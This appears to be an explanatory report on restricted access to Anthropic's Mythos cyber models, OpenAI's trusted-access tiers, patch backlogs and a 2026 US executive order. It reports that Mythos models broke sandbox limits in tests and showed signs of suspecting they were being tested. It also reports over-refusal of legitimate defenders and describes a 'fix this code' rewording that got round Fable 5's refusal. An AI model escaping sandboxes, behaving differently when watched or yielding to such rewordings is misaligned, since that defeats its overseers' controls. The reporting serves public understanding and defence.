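But attackers can do plenty of harm without a model like Mythos Preview, and withholding it can't prevent those attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* (2026) reports that attackers stole data from the education platform Canvas that month through a known flaw, then used the same flaw again eight days later because nobody had fixed it.

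### What defenders found

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

It is less clear that defenders needed Mythos Preview to find these flaws. Epoch AI points out that the project greatly increased spending on the search, and that defenders might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on older models. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a flaw is easier to recognise when someone already knows where it is.

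Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also suggest a modest gain. Its maintainers had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview produced five reports, one of which described a real vulnerability of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found better bugs than the earlier tools had. Since curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, there may have been little left to find.

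The model's severity ratings also call for some caution. At launch, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model often rated real flaws too severely.

If older models could have found most of the flaws, then much of the defensive benefit came from the credits, the publicity and the organised effort, which Anthropic could have provided without withholding the model. The case for withholding it depends mainly on denying attackers its skill at exploit development.

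### How many flaws were fixed

Finding flaws only helps if somebody fixes them, and at launch maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic had reported few of them by then because it was having people check the reports before sending them.

By November Anthropic had reported thousands of security flaws, and critics disputed how many had been fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. He counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives a total of 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, has a copy of the dashboard's figures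 for May.

| Count | Reported to open-source maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| VulnCheck, from the ledger of 2 November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two November counts. Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Of these, 217 also have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better guide to whether the head start worked, because a user with the fix is protected whether or not the ledger lists the flaw as fixed.

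Even 629 is low. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about three reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no more. The pace could improve, and Anthropic has said it probably misses some fixes. But Anthropic can add to the backlog faster than maintainers can reduce it. Garrity found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws since early September while marking only 15 more as fixed.

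The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they must confirm each report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic was also short of reviewers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws. It had sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

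That left maintainers to check the reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. It found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. In late October, curl began accepting low- and medium-severity reports only in public because it was receiving so many from all sources. Anyone can now read those reports before a fix exists, so defenders get no head start on these flaws.

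Companies that fix their own products have a better record. Neither November count includes those fixes, so both understate what the project achieved. Besides Mozilla's 271, Anthropic cites a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. But it also reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were fast because they were repairing their own code. A company with engineers available to make fixes could evidently do a lot without Mythos Preview.

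### Installing the fixes and the flaws attackers use

A released fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who install it late are at greater risk. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, such as the systems that control power grids and water treatment. Only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared having to shut down operations. A head start of several months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but is hardly enough for a power station that installs patches quarterly or whose supplier no longer writes them.

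VulnCheck also linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Garrity took this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but it could equally mean that the project worked and users installed the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. The figure also excludes unpublished flaws and may miss attacks that victims didn't notice. It does show that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of harm prevented, because attackers would have ignored most of them anyway.

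Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates therefore do not support Garrity's further claim that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Nor do they show how soon attackers would have found those flaws.

### How long the lead lasted

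On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security expert Bruce Schneier also concluded that the two models were comparable in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026).

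If GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, the restriction lost most of its purpose in under a month. Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt that the models were equal. Some comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development, which was weaker than the one partners received. Others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. On harder tests, the version partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development. But the sceptics are still right that no cyber catastrophe followed when GPT-5.5 went on general sale.

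The stronger lead did not last long either. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that GPT-5.6 had overtaken Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though OpenAI restricted that model's strongest security features. By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

Attackers had not necessarily caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI host their models and can block requests or close accounts, so an attacker's best chance of unrestricted access is a model with published weights.

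In July, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026) reported the UK institute's estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

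A downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, counting four to seven months from April. IAPS similarly expected Chinese models to reach that level by November. In May, Anthropic expected Mythos-level models to become widely available within six to twelve months, which means late November at the earliest.

These dates may be too early for exploit development, where Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of the trend. An executive at the security company Semgrep told SC Media in July that GLM-5.2 beat Claude models at spotting one common type of flaw, but that no downloadable model came close to Mythos at writing exploits.

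By these estimates, Anthropic probably gave defenders a head start of several months over attackers who rely on downloadable models. Large vendors could do a lot in that time, but many of the defenders who needed it most lacked the staff to use it. In November, when the head start was due to end under the most pessimistic forecasts, more than 4,000 reported open-source flaws were still unfixed.

### The objection that large companies gained protection first

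Most of the named launch partners are among the world's richest technology companies, and they had the model weeks or months before smaller organisations could use anything like it. IAPS objects that open-source maintainers have far fewer resources, although millions of products depend on their work. The $4 million in donations was about 4% of what Anthropic pledged. The credits could also help open-source projects, but Anthropic did not name all the participants, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the credit went to those projects.

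IAPS estimated that Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. An independent researcher is unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for bugs in a project that pays little or nothing for reports. IAPS also found no sign that the industrial control system makers Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric had joined.

Early access has commercial value too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a few months with the best available model could give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services.

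Anthropic answers that these companies write software that billions of people use, so a fix at Apple or Microsoft protects far more people than the company's own staff. That is a good reason to include them, but it does not explain why manufacturers of industrial equipment should wait even though their customers take longest to install fixes.

Anthropic did try to reach more defenders. It scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the Linux Foundation, which supports many such projects, was a partner from the start. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic later let partners share their findings with regulators and open-source maintainers. In August, Anthropic pledged another $35 million in credits for open-source security. These steps help find flaws, but maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle. Many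 of them would have benefited more from money to pay people to write and test fixes than from credits.

### Other explanations for the restriction

Some people doubt that safety was the real reason, or the only one. The most common alternative explanation is publicity. Garrity wrote that the lack of evidence at launch made him wonder whether the project was an overhyped marketing campaign. Built In reports that others saw it as posturing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, did not dispute that the model found dangerous flaws, but thought something about the data was suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

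If publicity were Anthropic's main motive, outside tests should show that its claims were exaggerated, and it should keep withholding details after the reason for secrecy has passed. So far its claims about exploit development have held up well, and its claims about discovery less well. Anthropic has also begun to publish details of individual flaws as the agreed periods of secrecy end, so Schneier's complaint carries less weight than in June. Both sides have commercial interests, though. Cornelißen, who runs a small AI scanning service, notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique with an advertisement.

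Defenders of the decision point out that others were worried too. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip mentions the UK AI Security Institute and Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, neither known for hype. Their concern is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it reveals little about Anthropic's motives, since a company can advertise a real danger.

Scarce computing capacity could also explain the limited release. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, and a company that cannot serve a model to everybody might prefer to say it is limiting access out of caution. Anthropic's records of its spare capacity in April would show whether it had enough for a wider release, but they are not public.

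The terms of access count against this explanation. A company that was merely short of computers could have raised the price or capped each customer's usage, and sold access to whoever would pay most. Anthropic instead allowed only security work and offered up to $100 million of free usage. The timing of Fable 5 fits both explanations, because nine weeks is long enough either to improve safeguards or to find more computers.

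A third suspicion is regulatory capture, in which a company encourages rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors cannot. A frightening model would help make the case for such rules. Anthropic's launch statement mentions talks with US officials and suggests that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of security work. Critics would need to show that Anthropic used Mythos Preview to argue for rules that burdened its rivals more than itself to support the charge.

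SC Media reports that the US government responded to the Mythos models' abilities with an export control directive, since lifted, that restricted access to Anthropic's newest versions. The directive shows that alarming a government is a risky way to seek an advantage, but it doesn't show that Anthropic foresaw the risk in April.

Anthropic could have had both motives, and the restriction could have been right even if the company also enjoyed the attention. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put the odds that Mythos's abilities had been overstated at 50/50. He argued in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* (Wiblin) that even if the model was only a small step beyond its rivals, people may have been paying too little attention to all of them. How society should respond depends on what the models can do and how fast they are improving, whichever company is ahead.

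## How restricted access works

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. By December 2026, security teams and, in some cases, individuals could apply for access to the model's successor. OpenAI had taken applications for its own security models since the spring. Both companies now use automated filters to stop the general public from using a model for risky security work. They relax those filters for people who can show, through a vetting process, who they are and what they do.

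### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5's safety classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous material on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They also look for attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. If a classifier flags a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

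This lets Anthropic sell the model's skill at coding and research to everyone without selling its skill at hacking. The fallback is also more useful to an innocent customer than a refusal, since Opus 4.8 can answer most ordinary questions. But a defender with a hard problem gets the weaker model when the stronger one would help most. Anyone who tests the public product may also be measuring a mixture of two models, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out.

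The filters were crude at first. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). Anthropic later fixed that particular mistake.

### The four categories of request

Most security skills are dual use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic has therefore published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and what they should allow.

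| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
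| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits an activity if it helps attackers far more than defenders or could cause very serious harm. Defenders also do some of these, such as evading security software, which they practise regularly. Anthropic still blocks help with evasion because real attackers do it too.

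Vetting is mainly for the high-risk dual-use category. A penetration tester and a criminal can type the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the target's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either from the text. Anthropic wrote that it expected to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be trustworthy.

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how three versions of GPT-5.5 respond to requests for help with a cyberattack. When a user asks for a demonstration attack on a published flaw, the public version refuses, but the version for approved defenders writes the code. When the user then asks to test the attack on a live website, the version for approved defenders refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, goes ahead. Nothing in the request proves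 that the user has permission to attack the website, so OpenAI has to rely on what it already knows about the user.

How much vulnerability discovery Anthropic allows in Fable 5 depends on what other companies' models can do. If many available models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, because blocking it would hinder defenders and barely slow attackers. This policy applies the idea of marginal risk to single requests, so the limit changes whenever a competitor's models improve. The limit is also hard to enforce, because a classifier can't determine from a request to check a program for flaws how obscure those flaws will be, although it may be able to do so from the answer.

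### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. This blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that a classifier might otherwise misjudge. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only routine defensive help.

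Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. The classifier the company added when Fable 5 returned to sale in July flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

The number of honest requests a filter blocks depends heavily on how rare attackers are. As an invented example, suppose users send a million requests about security and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 honest ones.

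| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 (90%) | 990 (99%) |
| Honest requests blocked | 19,980 (2%) | 99,900 (10%) |
| Honest requests blocked for each harmful one caught | About 22 | About 101 |

Even the narrow margin blocks 22 honest requests for each harmful one. Widening it blocks another 90 harmful requests and another 79,920 honest ones, or 888 honest requests for each additional harmful one. The wider margin could be worthwhile if one of those 90 requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it would not be if the same users could get equivalent help from another model.

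Now suppose that vetted users send a million requests and only 10 are harmful. The wide margin would block about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught. This is the best argument for relaxing the filters for people who pass a check. But a dishonest person who passes the check then faces fewer obstacles than the public does.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

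Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible even with fewer blocks. In the invented example, the wide margin produces 100,890 blocks, of which only 990 stop anything harmful, so a better classifier could remove 60% of the blocks without missing any more attacks. But a looser classifier would also produce fewer blocks. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests each version catches.

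### Inviting defenders or letting them apply

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Users could get fewer refusals on security work by sending a photo of a government identity document to Persona, an identity-checking company (Willison, 2026). On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers. Users in the highest tier could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

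OpenAI's announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", though it doesn't mention Anthropic. OpenAI argued that the danger depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model, so a developer should publish objective criteria, automate the checks as far as it can, and admit every legitimate defender who passes. An invitation list tends to favour organisations the developer already knows, and it leaves most defenders out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that giving 200 organisations a capability barely helps the industry.

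Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* defends limiting access to a small group on the ground that strong enough safeguards did not yet exist. Without them, a developer's main remaining control is choosing who can use the model. With only 50 organisations, a company can get to know each one and has fewer accounts to protect from theft. A mistake would also have been more serious for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Mythos Preview was far better than other models at developing exploits. OpenAI had mainly trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests, and it was barely more capable than the publicly available GPT-5.5.

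Limiting access to a small group was reasonable in April for that reason, but the argument weakened as safeguards improved and other models caught up. OpenAI was also less open than its principles suggest. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, and Willison noted that anyone who wanted the best tools still had to fill in a separate application. OpenAI still considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about who deserves access that an identity check can't automate.

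In October, Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos models through its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models.

Some defenders who qualify for access cannot afford to use the models much. The price of Anthropic's restricted model has fallen by about two thirds, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

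### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI divided its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August 2026. Anthropic's programme has three. The table shows both programmes after the November releases of Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Models with relaxed cyber limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and others |
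| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, exploit development | The same models |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol and several others, but not GPT-6.2 Astra |
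| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit development, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6-Cyber and others; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

At Anthropic, a user's tier determines which requests the safeguards allow. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including help with extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. At OpenAI, the tier also determines which models the user can use.

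OpenAI's Blue tier switches off the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests because OpenAI trained it to. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the company's own tests of how often its models would help with advanced tasks such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with its ordinary filters and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Red, completed 95.0%.

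Blue access therefore helps with everyday defence but makes almost no difference to offensive work. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of the same requests, so researchers who had passed OpenAI's stricter checks were still often refused. OpenAI wrote the test, which measures how often a model helps but not the quality of its help.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had partly swapped positions. An independent bug hunter can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest security model, with relaxed limits on defensive work. OpenAI, which had objected to choosing defenders centrally, now reserves the relaxed version of its best general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for organisations it has approved for Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red, and those with Daybreak Blue get GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI said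 it was working to extend relaxed limits on the earlier GPT-6 Astra to Blue users, but so far only those in an organisation with Red approval have them.

### How the companies check identity and purpose

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a passport or similar photo identification, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also provide a legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

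Red Team applicants need evidence that they do red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

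OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Organisations go through a separate process.

These checks are much better at establishing who testers are than what they intend to do. A qualified tester with a clean record can still attack a system without its owner's permission, and the developer has only the tester's word that the owner agreed to the test. Both companies reduce this risk by limiting ordinary approval to internal work. At Anthropic, a security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service it offers.

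An honest user can also lose control of an account. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys, which let programs log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require logins that resist phishing. OpenAI first told individual users to have a security key by 1 September, then extended the deadline to 1 October for existing users. For GPT-6 Cyber, organisations that connect their own software to the model must also register the network addresses they will use. These measures make stolen passwords less useful, but they don't stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

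### What the companies record and how access ends

The companies also monitor approved users, since nobody can prove good intentions in advance. Anthropic requires enrolled customers to let it retain their data by default so it can look for misuse, and staff can review conversations that automated checks flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 30 days as the default retention period for the public model.

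Security teams have good reason to dislike data retention, because their prompts may describe unfixed flaws in their own products, and anyone who stole the records would learn about them. Anthropic therefore lets organisations that already have an exemption use the programme for internal work without retention. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, cannot yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there. Anthropic is building a system that would run automated checks on records in the customer's own storage.

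OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might not be available to customers whose activity it could not see. It now allows some GPT-6 Cyber projects to run without data retention if another form of safety checking is in place.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a Red Team customer using the developer platform gives more people access than the limit allows, all its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI removes approval from individuals who switch off the required account security, and they must repeat the identity check and reapply. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or say which check caused it.

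### Giving customers the results without the model

Both companies also serve defenders who have no direct access to the restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches has far less control over it. The code scans that Anthropic began offering business customers in August work this way. They now use Mythos 5.2, and customers don't have to join the verification programme to use them.

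OpenAI works through consultancies and security companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps access to the model and agrees on the limits of each job with the customer. This suits a small hospital or utility without security specialists, but not an independent researcher, who needs to ask the model unexpected questions. Some risk remains because even a description of a flaw can help someone write an attack.

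### Where the limits fail

OpenAI has admitted to one error in its vetting, a technical problem that it found in its verification process. It fixed the problem and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. Those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were affected or whether any unqualified users had gained access. Automated checks make wide access possible, but a single fault in them can affect many accounts at once.

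Vetting the user also leaves the model's own behaviour unchecked. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with reduced safeguards is riskier because people may misuse it and because it may do harm unprompted, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The company encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before the model takes them.

Anthropic has tested for the same problem with more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The improvement matters most for vetted users, who run the model with fewer limits. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, so Mythos 5.2 may behave worse in real work.

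Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many legitimate defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. Both companies warn even approved users that the safeguards will sometimes block permitted work. The rules also favour established firms. A large company can enrol dozens of staff, but a skilled independent tester cannot get Red Team Access or Daybreak Red as an individual.

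Defenders outside the United States face further obstacles. After the US government lifted the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad, even though Fable 5 was about to return worldwide. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI cannot approve even well-qualified applicants there. A water company there may be able to hire one of OpenAI's partner firms, but it cannot get the restricted models directly from OpenAI.

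## When a government limits a release

In the cases described so far, the company decided who to deny access. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then asked OpenAI to hold one back. Days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of new models and denied any plan to license them.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It applies to any "covered frontier model", and the only test is skill at cyber operations, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Officials had 60 days to build a classified set of cyber tests and decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic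 intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

Under the order, developers can voluntarily ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government gets access before those partners do, so the review is meant to precede even a restricted release like Project Glasswing. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

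Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws, and the order's last section preserves the powers that agencies already have. That last section also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company that received a binding instruction under another law could not rely on section 3(c) to resist it.

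### How officials have carried it out

The government was testing models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role and puts the NSA in charge of the threshold. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

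In early August the White House presented the finished framework to the leading companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said it defines neither condition clearly. Under the framework, developers should submit a version close to the one they will launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, where even the developer's staff may have limited use of it.

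Models with published weights appear to be exempt. The exemption would cover releases that nobody can reverse, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some American companies that publish weights are unhappy about it because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, so outsiders cannot learn how officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted, yet the White House has withheld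 the framework too. The security argument gives little reason to do so, because an adversary would learn little about exploits from a list of deadlines and reviewing agencies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and who has access to it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak,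 but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's.

White House officials asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives differing accounts of 12 June. An official described hours of talks early that day in which the administration failed to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States.

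Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the directive covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when chief executive Dario Amodei realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

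Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The same official said that CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and that the heads of several agencies approved the later ones. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

### What the jailbreak showed

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) summarises her account in *‘Fix this code’*. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and it wrote patches, which the researchers turned by hand into scripts for testing the fixes. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws.

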